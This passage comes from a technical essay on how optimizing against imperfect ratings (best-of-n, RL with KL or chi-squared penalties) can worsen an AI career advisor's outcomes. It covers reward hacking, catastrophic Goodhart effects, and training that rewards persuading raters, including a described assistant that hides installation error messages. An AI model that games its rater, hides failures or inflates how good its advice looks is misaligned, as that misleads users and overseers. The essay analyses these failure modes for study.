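This fraction is the correlation r, which equals 0.2 when the irrelevant features contribute 24 times as much variance as the relevant ones. The fraction doesn't depend on n, so drawing more answers never closes the gap with a perfect judge.

### More plans or better ratings

In the table, the expected outcome is 0.77 both for ten plans with r at 0.5 and for ten thousand plans with r at 0.2. With ten plans, a moderate improvement in the ratings, from an r of 0.2 to 0.5, therefore raises the expected outcome as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of plans.

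This happens because the gain is proportional to r but grows very slowly with n. As Yu and colleagues note, Mₙ never exceeds √(2 ln n). Doubling the gain from choosing among ten plans would take nearly 600 plans, and even the best-rated of 60,000 would have an expected outcome of only 0.86 at r = 0.2.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, found a similar trade-off in a model of drug discovery. Drug companies screen huge numbers of molecules with laboratory and animal tests that only partly predict what will work in patients. In the model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test and the clinical result could offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in brute-force screening efficiency. The selection formula gives a similar figure for career plans, where picking the top-rated of about 120 plans at r = 0.3 does as well as picking the top-rated of 10,000 at r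 = 0.2.

Scannell and Bosley use their result to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists learned to make and test molecules far faster. They suggest that the average test became a worse predictor of results in patients, and that even a small decline could have cancelled the gains in speed. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any search that relies on a weak predictor. A developer with the budget for either more drafts of each plan or more careful ratings should usually choose the ratings, if better ones are possible.

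### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's rating and its outcome the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a person who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the individual estimates is biased.

In a small example of theirs, two options are equally good, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. The decision maker picks an option with the highest estimate, so she overestimates her choice 75% of the time, even though neither estimate is biased.

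*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the general proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen option's overestimate averages at least zero.

The curse is worst when the options are equally good. With ten such options, the expected disappointment is 1.54 standard deviations of the estimates (M₁₀), because the winner's lead is entirely due to error. The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 and a 73% chance of choosing the best. When the values are three standard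 deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chance rises to 98%. The original article gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case because of a simulation error.

Errors that all the options share do less damage than errors that differ between them, because shared errors don't change which option is rated highest.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The system scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions never used for selection. With 16 test questions, the system's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256,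 the gap was only 1 to 5 points.

They found the same pattern in GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions. On one task with 16 test questions, GEPA reported an improvement of 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. On a second task, it reported 18.8 points when the real gain was about 1. These tests have right answers, so their scores are much more reliable than ratings of career plans. Selection still helped a lot on the first task, even though the reported gain was about twice the real one.

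### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker already knew about options of that kind. This pulls extreme estimates back toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the normal model, it means multiplying the standardized rating by r, which lowers the accountant's plan from 3.24 to 0.65. With the right r, the average disappointment is zero.

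The correction doesn't change which plan she picks, because multiplying all 1,000 ratings by 0.2 leaves them in the same order. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments after an experiment, makes this point in terms of regret, the amount a decision maker loses by not picking the best option. Regret depends only on which option she picks, not on what she believed about it.

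*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the true effects of different plans on a person's yearly income have a standard deviation of $10,000. One rater glances at a bold plan and estimates that it would earn her $30,000 a year more than the average plan, with a typical error of $30,000. A careful panel estimates that a cautious plan would earn her $10,000 more than average, with a typical error of $10,000. Shrinkage cuts the first estimate by 90%, to $3,000, and the second by half, to $5,000, so the cautious plan now has the higher estimate.

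It also matters whether she already has a good plan, because the selection formula compares the winner with the base policy's average plan, and she might have a better one from a friend who runs a practice. Suppose the friend's plan has an expected outcome one standard deviation above that average. At r = 0.2, switching to the best-rated of 1,000 drafts would lower her expected outcome by 0.35 standard deviations. She should switch only for a plan rated more than five standard deviations above average, which even 10,000 drafts would almost never produce.

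Hu and Tang saw this happen when they started from instructions that were already good and used 16 test questions. The system reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but its real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other. Shrinkage worked less well than the theory suggests. Stricter rules for accepting a new version improved single decisions on fresh questions, but over whole runs they did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

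Another way to avoid an inflated estimate is to have one panel rate all 1,000 plans and a second panel, which hasn't seen the first panel's scores, rate only the winner. The second panel's random errors played no part in picking the winner, so its average isn't inflated. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. A second panel doesn't protect against a weakness that both panels share, such as a preference for confident prose.

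Shrinkage has a similar limit, because it requires knowing r. Nobody has measured r for ten-year career plans. If a company assumes 0.2 and the true value is 0.05, its corrected forecast of 0.65 is still four times what it should be.

Overconfidence can do harm that the formula leaves out, because it can change how a person follows a plan. A woman who believes her plan is one of the best in a thousand may put all $60,000 into the new practice. If she knew the plan had a one-in-four chance of turning out worse than average, she would probably keep some savings back.

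### Three causes of the same correlation

A low r can come from luck in the outcome, from random noise in the ratings, or from systematic rater error. Suppose these are independent of one another and of the plan's true value, meaning the average outcome it would produce for people in her position. Then

r = Q / √((Q + L) × (Q + N + S))

where Q is the variance of the plans' true values, L is the variance from luck, N is the variance from random rater noise, and S is the variance from systematic rater error. N and S appear only as a sum, so r can't distinguish them, and a large L can produce the same r as a large N or S.

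Incomes again make this concrete. Let the yearly incomes of people who follow the base policy's plans have a standard deviation of $10,000, and let raters estimate in dollars how much each plan would add to the average. Each of the following cases gives an r of 0.2:

- **Luck.** The plans' true effects have a standard deviation of only $2,000, and recessions, illnesses and chance meetings account for the rest of the variation in income. The raters know every plan's true effect exactly.
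- **Random noise.** There is no luck, and the plans' true effects have a standard deviation of $10,000. The raters' errors have a standard deviation of $49,000 and depend on things like mood and tiredness.
- **Systematic error.** The numbers are the same as for random noise, but the errors come from the text of the plans. The raters overestimate plans written in confident prose and underestimate hesitant ones.

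If the errors follow a bell curve, one round of choosing the best of 1,000 plans raises the accountant's expected income by about $6,500 a year. The gain is the same whether the errors come from features of the answers, as in Yu and colleagues' model, or are random, as in Smith and Winkler's examples.

Her expectations differ greatly among the three cases, however. With perfect raters and a lot of luck, the estimate for the winning plan is also $6,500, so the optimizer's curse disappears even though r is only 0.2. In the other two cases, the estimate is about $162,000, or 25 times too high. No sensible rater would write down such a number, but a score of 7 out of 7 isn't in dollars, and the accountant can't tell from the score that it mostly reflects error.

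Of the three causes, adding raters reduces only random noise. If 24 people with independent errors rate every plan, averaging their ratings raises r from 0.2 to 0.71, and the expected gain from the best-rated of 1,000 plans rises from $6,500 to about $22,900. If the cause is luck or systematic error, the 23 extra ratings don't help because they all match the first. Scannell and Bosley similarly distinguish between a test's reliability and its predictive validity, and larger samples improve only the reliability.

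| Cause of the low r | Averaging many ratings of each plan | Averaging outcomes over many people who follow each plan | Can training exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the outcome | No change | Raises r | No |
| Random rater noise | Raises r | No change | Not with enough ratings |
| Systematic rater error | No change | No change | Yes |

Agreement among raters is therefore ambiguous. Raters who all give a plan a 6 may be excellent judges in a field where outcomes depend mostly on luck, or they may share a prejudice. To find out which, a researcher would need many people to follow each plan for ten years and would then have to compare their outcomes with the ratings. If luck accounts for 96% of the variance in outcomes, the correlation between ratings and outcomes cannot exceed 0.2, and money spent on better raters in the hope of reaching 0.5 is wasted.

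### Why training treats them differently

Best-of-n chooses once from plans the base policy has already written. Training repeats the process over many thousands of requests and changes what the advisor writes, so it matters whether an error recurs.

Selecting the best-rated advice can't exploit luck in this way. Raters give foresight ratings before a recession or a lucky meeting happens, so luck doesn't affect the reward.

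Random errors mostly cancel out across many ratings. For example, a tired rater may mark down a good plan, while a cheerful one overrates a similar plan. These errors slow the advisor's learning but don't push it consistently in either direction.

Even a tiny systematic error doesn't average out over many ratings. Suppose each rating on the seven-point scale contains random noise with a standard deviation of one point, and confident wording adds a tenth of a point. When a rater compares two equally good plans, the confident one wins 52.8% of the time, which nobody would notice. Over 10,000 comparisons, it wins about 5,280 times, but chance alone would seldom produce more than 5,100 wins. A reward model trained on those comparisons can learn the pattern, and the advisor can then write plans that sound more confident than anything the base policy would produce.

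A reward model trained on too few comparisons turns some of the raters' random errors into systematic ones. If the only plan that mentioned a franchise happened to reach a cheerful rater, the reward model may score every later franchise plan too high, and the advisor can learn this bias. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that optimization can systematically exploit a model's prediction errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

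In Hu and Tang's systems, this error grew when every round used the same test questions. With 16 questions, the test overstated the gain from rewrites accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, and by 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds. With 256 questions, the overstatement rose from 0.1 to 1.7 points. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and above that, more data led to better true scores and less over-optimization. A developer can therefore remove this kind of error by paying for more ratings, but more ratings from the same sort of people only make the reward model match their shared preferences more precisely.

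### Why weak ratings don't reverse the gain

In the normal model, the expected outcome is r times a number that grows with n, so drawing more plans raises the accountant's expected outcome for any positive r, however small. Weak ratings waste most of the effort of producing and judging the plans, and they make the top-rated plan look much better than it is, but that plan still does better on average than the base policy's average plan.

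The result doesn't require normal distributions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that stronger optimization can raise the expected outcome without limit if the rating errors are independent of the true value, extreme errors are rare enough, and outcomes have no upper bound. They also say that independence probably fails in practice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score eventually fell as the measured score rose, so either the errors violated the assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect caused the fall.

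## When stronger optimization makes the advice worse

In the normal model, a higher rating means a better expected outcome, however high the rating goes. Real ratings may not behave that way at the extremes. One rare kind of bad advice that raters score very highly is enough to turn the gain from selection into a loss, while hardly changing r.

### One bad plan in a thousand

Suppose one in every 1,000 plans the base policy writes for the accountant relies on a tax scheme. The scheme seems to halve her tax bill, and raters don't know that the tax authority will reject it a few years later. It raises the plan's rating by 10 standard deviations and lowers its expected outcome by 1, both measured in standard deviations of the ordinary plans. Among those plans, r is still 0.2.

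Over all the plans together, the correlation is

r = (0.2 − 10 × 1 × 0.001) / √((1 + 10² × 0.001) × (1 + 1² × 0.001)) ≈ 0.18

A researcher would struggle to notice the difference, because someone who followed 300 plans for ten years would have a 74% chance of never encountering the scheme.

Best-of-n finds the scheme much faster. The 10-point bonus lifts even a mediocre plan above the best of many thousands of ordinary ones, so best-of-n selects a plan with the scheme whenever at least one of the n plans contains it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

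| Plans drawn (n) | Chance that the winner contains the scheme | Expected gain | Expected gain if the scheme didn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.36 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | −0.70 | 0.77 |

The gain peaks at about 0.38 when n is around 55 and falls to zero before n reaches 500. The winner's average rating keeps rising, from 1.6 with ten plans to 11.5 with ten thousand, so the developer can't tell from the ratings that the advice has become worse than the base policy's average.

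This is extremal Goodhart. A higher rating predicts a better outcome up to a rating of about 5, but above 5.7 a plan is more likely to contain the scheme than to be brilliant. The base policy almost never writes plans rated that high, so they barely affect r, but strong optimization selects almost only these plans.

### When the largest errors decide the winner

The 10-point bonus is an unusually large error, and the effect of optimization depends heavily on how large the largest errors are. Kwa and colleagues model a rating as the outcome plus an error. Their result that optimization keeps helping assumes that errors are independent of the outcome and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. The normal distribution is light-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than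 any exponential function of t.

If errors are normally distributed, a plan with a rating of 20 is most likely both very good and overrated. If errors are heavy-tailed and outcomes aren't, it is most likely an ordinary plan with one enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove that in the second case, the average outcome of plans rated above t returns to the average of all plans as t increases, so selecting for higher ratings eventually does no better than picking plans at random.

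Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning, where developers hope that limiting KL divergence from the base policy will keep rating errors under control. Suppose the chance that a plan's rating exceeds t is 1/t³, so one plan in a billion has a rating above 1,000. An advisor that writes such plans one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises its average rating by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of 0.013. If it instead writes plans rated above a million one time in a million, it gets the same increase at a KL divergence of 0.00003. In this way, the average rating can reach any level with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while nearly all the advice stays the same and the average outcome stays at the base policy's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

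The trick doesn't work when ratings have light tails. If ratings are normally distributed, an advisor that writes plans rated above 10 one time in ten raises its average rating by about 1, but its KL divergence is about 5. Shifting all its plans slightly toward higher ratings would produce the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.5.

The theorem shows that such advisors exist, but training might never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ratings and divergence would both keep growing, in which case outcomes could still improve. The name also overstates the damage in the accountant's case, since she would get roughly the advice that the base policy gives everyone. Heavy tails alone explain why a gain would disappear, but not why outcomes would become worse than under the base policy.

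### Are the errors independent of quality?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One had 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, called Starling, had 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 texts from a chatbot. Most of the scores were roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores for random strings showed ambiguous signs of a heavier tail.

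Random samples seldom include extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. This is good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, although a stronger search might have found worse sequences. It is weaker evidence about human raters, or about the much larger reward models of 2026.

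Light tails help only if rating errors are also unrelated to outcomes, and that assumption is the weaker part of the argument. In the accountant's tax scheme example, the errors have light tails, since they never go far beyond 10. The scheme still does damage because the plans that raters overrate are also bad.

Accepting only the highest-rated plans can lead to worse outcomes than setting a lower bar, even when rating errors don't favor bad plans. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, raters make errors only about middling plans, those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero, so raters are unbiased at every level of quality, and r is 0.52. Plans rated above 1 have an average outcome of 0.74, but those rated above 3 average only 0.34, because nearly all of them are middling plans that raters overestimated.

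This pattern seems realistic for career advice, because raters can recognize a terrible plan, and perhaps an excellent one, more reliably than they can rank the ordinary plans in between. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality also explains the falling true scores that Gao and colleagues observed.

### What a correlation can guarantee

If optimization can do harm when r is 0.18, a developer may ask what r guarantees. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) answers this without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. A proxy, here the rating, is whatever measure an AI system optimizes in place of the true goal. The paper calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true goal, measured on the base policy's behavior, is r, with r above zero. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy achieves less of the true goal than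 the base policy did.

One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to reduce everyone's commuting time. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But the cars optimized for speed blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the drivers waiting on the ramps never finished their commutes. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so this behavior had no effect on the original correlation between speed and commuting time.

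Their Theorem 5.1 limits how bad things can get. With U for the rating and V for the outcome, it reads

(J(π, V) − J(π₀, V)) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(J(π, U) − J(π₀, U)) / σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the optimized advisor and π₀ is the base policy.
- J(π, V) is the average outcome of the optimized advisor's advice, and J(π, U) is its average rating.
- σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of outcomes and ratings over the base policy's advice, and r is their correlation over the same advice.
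- χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the base policy. For each plan, divide its probability under the optimized advisor by its probability under the base policy and subtract 1. The divergence is the average of that number over the optimized advisor's plans.

The left side is the gain in outcome, and the right side is a lower bound on it. The theorem requires that the optimized advisor never write anything the base policy couldn't have written. The probabilities are those of the advisor's possible answers if it gives a single answer, or of the situations a system reaches and the actions it takes there if it acts over many steps.

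Over the base policy's plans, a standardized rating equals r times the standardized outcome plus an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Moving to a new set of plans at a chi-squared distance of χ² from the base policy's can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² of its standard deviations under the base policy. Errors can therefore explain at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² of the increase in ratings. Any increase beyond that must come from better outcomes, so the average outcome must improve by at least the excess divided by r, measured in standard deviations.

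The theorem therefore certifies a gain only if

rating gain / √χ² > √(1 − r²)

where the rating gain is in standard deviations. Take the mildest possible optimization, choosing the better-rated of two plans. With normal ratings, the rating gain is 0.564 and √χ² is 0.577, a ratio of 0.977. At r = 0.2 the ratio has to exceed 0.980, so the test just fails. At r = 0.3 it has to exceed 0.954, and the test passes. More selection quickly makes it harder to pass.

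| Plans drawn (n) | Rating gain | √χ² | Ratio | Smallest r that certifies a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.15 | 0.99 |

No measured correlation for foresight ratings is close to 0.93. So for career advice, the theorem guarantees almost nothing beyond a choice between two plans, and it may not cover even that choice.

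Picking plans by rating can improve outcomes even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If the normal model holds, picking the higher-rated of two plans at r = 0.2 improves the expected outcome by 0.11. The theorem can't guarantee this because it covers every relation between ratings and outcomes with that correlation, including very strange ones.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case among all those relations. If g is the rating gain, the smallest possible gain in outcome is

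r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The formula crosses zero at the same point as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, so the table doesn't change. It also shows that r only loosely constrains the outcome under strong optimization. For the highest-rated of 1,000 plans at r = 0.2, the worst case is a loss of 21 standard deviations, and by the same reasoning the best case is a gain of 22. The normal model's gain of 0.65 and the tax scheme's loss of 0.36 are both near the middle of that range.

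A loss of 21 standard deviations is absurd for a career. If incomes under the base policy's plans had a standard deviation of $10,000, that loss would mean earning $210,000 a year less than average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that preparing for every conceivable reward can make a system too cautious. To avoid this, they assume that the true goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as income and free time, with unknown weights. This rules out the absurd cases and gives better worst-case results when the list of features is right, but the advantage shrank in their tests when the true goal included features missing from the list. Nobody can be confident of having listed everything that will matter for a ten-year plan.

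### Curves that rise and then fall

Whether real systems behave more like the normal model or more like the tax scheme is a question for experiments. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, where a large reward model acted as the true judge, the true score rose at first and later fell. They fitted two formulas to it, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
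- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α makes the gain grow faster at first, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner. In the best-of-n formula, the gain falls to zero when d is twice its value at the peak, which is four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

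They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, as when a reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which suggests that they scored unusual answers more reliably. They were surprised that a larger policy didn't peak any sooner. One with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

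Later work found the same pattern with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and notes that it can appear before training finishes one pass through the data.

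The most recent experiments use stronger judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, while other language models judged which of two stories was better. A fixed 32-billion-parameter evaluator, trained on readers' votes on Reddit, stood in for the true judge. They measured progress in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before each verdict, the writing model's score rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the evaluator would prefer the 803-point version's stories about 85% of the time.

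That judge agreed with the evaluator on 83% of pairs of human-written stories, compared with 60% for the same model before it was trained as a judge. Yet by the end of the run, training with the untrained judge had produced the better story writer, at 542 points. Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that gave a verdict without reasoning. These were less accurate on the human stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with them produced story writers with a higher peak score.

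Accuracy on a fixed set of stories resembles r on the base policy's plans because both measure how good the judgments are before optimization changes what is being judged. In this study, that accuracy was a poor guide to which judge to optimize against. The comparison has two weaknesses: the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and a smaller check with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

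In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the largest gain an advisor can achieve grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and the optimal KL divergence grows with log M. They tested the first prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak true score followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Taken at face value, the formula implies that this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the largest achievable gain by only about 40%.

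Even that is optimistic for the accountant, because the comparisons in their setup come from the true judge, with or without random noise. More comparisons wouldn't remove the raters' shared liking for the tax scheme, so the best place to stop would still be around 55 plans.

The experiments by Gao, Raychev, Aouad and their colleagues all use a model as the true judge, and none of them follows anyone who took the advice. They show that true scores often rise and then fall as a system optimizes against an imperfect copy of a judge. When the judge is a person guessing ten years ahead, the person's errors add to the copy's. That is a reason to expect outcomes to peak earlier, but no experiment has measured when they would.

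### Stopping early

If the gain rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop optimizing near the peak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this idea some theoretical support. It studies agents that optimize an imperfect description of which outcomes are good. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent ends in catastrophe unless the description contains an impractically large amount of information. With limited optimization, however, even a description containing very little information can improve on the starting point. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

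The theorem shows that a suitable description and pressure exist, but it does not provide a method for finding them. It applies to advisors only by analogy, because it concerns objectives that score outcomes, whereas a foresight rating scores the advice itself.

Small values of n are attractive for safety because best-of-n can't make any kind of plan more than n times as common as it was before selection. If one plan in 1,000 contains the tax scheme, then with ten draws at most one winner in 100 will contain it, however much raters love it. The same limit applies to every other rare flaw, including those nobody has thought of.

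Stopping at 100 plans instead of 1,000 leaves the accountant 0.15 standard deviations worse off if there are no such flaws, while going on to 1,000 leaves her 0.72 worse off if the scheme exists. On these numbers, drawing 1,000 plans is the better choice only if the developer puts the chance of such a flaw below about 17%. Drawing only ten would be too cautious, because drawing 100 gives her a better outcome in either case.

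Finding the peak is harder than deciding to stop there. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer an algorithm to find the "hacking threshold", the point after which true reward declines. The algorithm needs a set of answers with both ratings and true rewards. A developer can get this data within minutes for mathematics problems but lacks it for ten-year plans.

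Khalaf and colleagues also argue that true reward under best-of-n can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The tax scheme fits none of these patterns, because its gain rises, falls to about −0.78 near n = 4,000, and then slowly rises again. The second rise happens because the system is by then choosing the best of several plans that all contain the scheme. Even a developer with some outcome data could therefore be misled by an improvement at high n, where the advice is still much worse than the base policy's.

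Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the advisor changes and retrain the reward model on them. In the formula of Gao and colleagues, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the true score, under simplifying assumptions that they didn't test. Retraining helps where the reward model has misjudged the raters, because raters see the strange new answers and mark them down. It doesn't help with the tax scheme, which raters would keep rating highly.

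### Staying close to the base policy

Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning worked much like stopping training early. It kept the advisor closer to the base policy, but at any distance from that policy, the true score was no higher than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training setup.

The choice between a KL and a chi-squared penalty matters when the danger is advice that the base policy rarely gives. If an advisor writes only plans of a kind that made up 1% of the base policy's output, its KL divergence from the base policy is 4.6 and its chi-squared divergence is 99. If that kind made up only 0.1%, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. Making the advice ten times rarer therefore increases a KL penalty by only half, but increases a chi-squared penalty about tenfold. Laidlaw and colleagues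 recommend chi-squared for this reason and because their theorem uses it.

In the tax scheme example, the optimization method can determine whether the advice gets better or worse. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if it works perfectly, multiplies each plan's probability by a number that grows exponentially with its rating, so a 10-point bonus makes plans with the scheme much more likely. Best-of-n uses only the order of the ratings, so winning by 10 points is no better than winning by one. At a KL divergence of 3, half the plans from the KL-penalized advisor contain the scheme, and the expected gain is −0.36. Best-of-55 has the same KL divergence but an expected gain of 0.38.

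The next table gives the highest expected gain each method could reach in this example if the developer knew exactly how hard to optimize.

| Method | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 0.04 |
| The same, with all ratings above 3 counted as 3 | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning with a chi-squared penalty | 0.26 |
| Best-of-n | 0.38 |

The methods could rank differently in another example. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score than best-of-n.

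Capping the ratings helps because it removes most of the scheme's advantage. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but that a cap can cause its own errors. An AI that trades stocks for a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Similarly, an advisor with capped ratings has no incentive to look for the rare plan that really is extraordinary.

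Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Optimization without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while optimization with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five runs, and the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread among the KL runs.

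Both penalties prevented the collapse, but neither allowed much improvement. The better one gained 0.57 over the base policy, compared with a loss of 7.21 without a penalty. The researchers chose each penalty's strength by checking which gave the highest true reward, so these figures show what a well-chosen penalty can do. But someone training a career advisor would have to choose the strength without seeing any outcomes.

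In theory, r could determine how strong the penalty should be, because Laidlaw and colleagues derive a strength proportional to √(1 − r²). But at low correlations that factor hardly changes with r. It is 0.98 at r = 0.2 and 0.999 at r = 0.05, although in the normal model the same rise in ratings predicts four times as much improvement in outcomes at r = 0.2. Liu and colleagues, whose method also needs a value for r, say there is no principled way to choose it yet. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was r = 0.4 for their chatbot.

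All these limits discourage advice that the base policy rarely gives, so they do little about faults that are already common. If half of the base policy's plans sound more confident than the evidence justifies, an advisor can sound that way every time with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.7 and a chi-squared divergence of 1. Any penalty strict enough to prevent that would also prevent useful improvement.

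## How training rewards persuading the rater

Confident wording raises ratings because a rater scoring a ten-year plan has to guess most of what matters. The rater can check parts of the accountant's plan today, such as whether her savings would cover a year of rent. The rest of the rating is a forecast of how she will be doing in 2036. Much of what the rater knows about that future comes from the plan, so the advisor influences the forecast its reward depends on.

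Liang and colleagues define a person's "foresight value" as the outcome the person expects, given what they believe after talking to the AI. Advice can raise that value by improving the person's prospects or by changing only their beliefs. They call the second result "positive illusion", in which the AI invents or exaggerates good points and leaves out or plays down bad ones.

Training can reward persuasion without any intention to deceive. If raters slightly prefer plans that don't mention how often new practices fail, training gradually removes that warning, through the same process that makes correct arithmetic more common.

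Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general version of this. Their raters see only part of what an AI did and judge it by what they believe happened. Training then favors whatever looks best to the rater. If the best-looking behavior isn't truly the best, and the truly best behavior doesn't look the best, the trained AI must show at least one of two faults:

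- **Deceptive inflation:** the AI gets higher ratings by making the rater overestimate its results. In their example, a software assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation, and a rater who isn't suspicious enough prefers the clean log.
- **Overjustification:** the AI gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

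A career plan has both faults if it omits the failure rate and fills three pages with arguments for its advice when they should have covered taxes and insurance.

### A model of quality and persuasion

A small model shows when this makes the advice worse. Let q be a plan's quality and p its persuasiveness, meaning whatever makes the accountant's future look better to a rater without making it better. The advisor can't maximize both, because a plan has limited space, and a warning that improves it may also make it less appealing. The model gives the advisor a fixed budget B:

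q² + p² = B²

The rating and the outcome are

U = wq + mp

V = q − hp

w is how strongly the rating responds to quality, and m is how strongly it responds to persuasion. h is the harm from persuasion, which arises because people follow a persuasive bad plan further, put more money into it and take longer to give it up. An outcome of 0 means the accountant does as well as she would have with no plan.

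With this budget, the first bit of persuasion is almost free. Raising p from 0 to 0.1B lowers quality by only 0.005B. An advisor optimized for ratings keeps trading quality for persuasion until the next step would lose as much rating as it gains, which happens when q/p = w/m. The outcome is then

V = B × (w − hm) / √(w² + m²)

With m = 1 and h = 0.5, this gives the following results.

| w | Quality | Persuasion | Rating | Outcome |
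|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.89B | 0.45B | 2.24B | +0.67B |
| 0.8 | 0.62B | 0.78B | 1.28B | +0.23B |
| 0.5 | 0.45B | 0.89B | 1.12B | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.29B | 0.96B | 1.04B | −0.19B |

A plan with no persuasion would have an outcome of B in every row. At w = 0.3, the optimized plan's outcome is 0.71B lower because its quality is lower, and another 0.48B lower because the accountant follows it too far.

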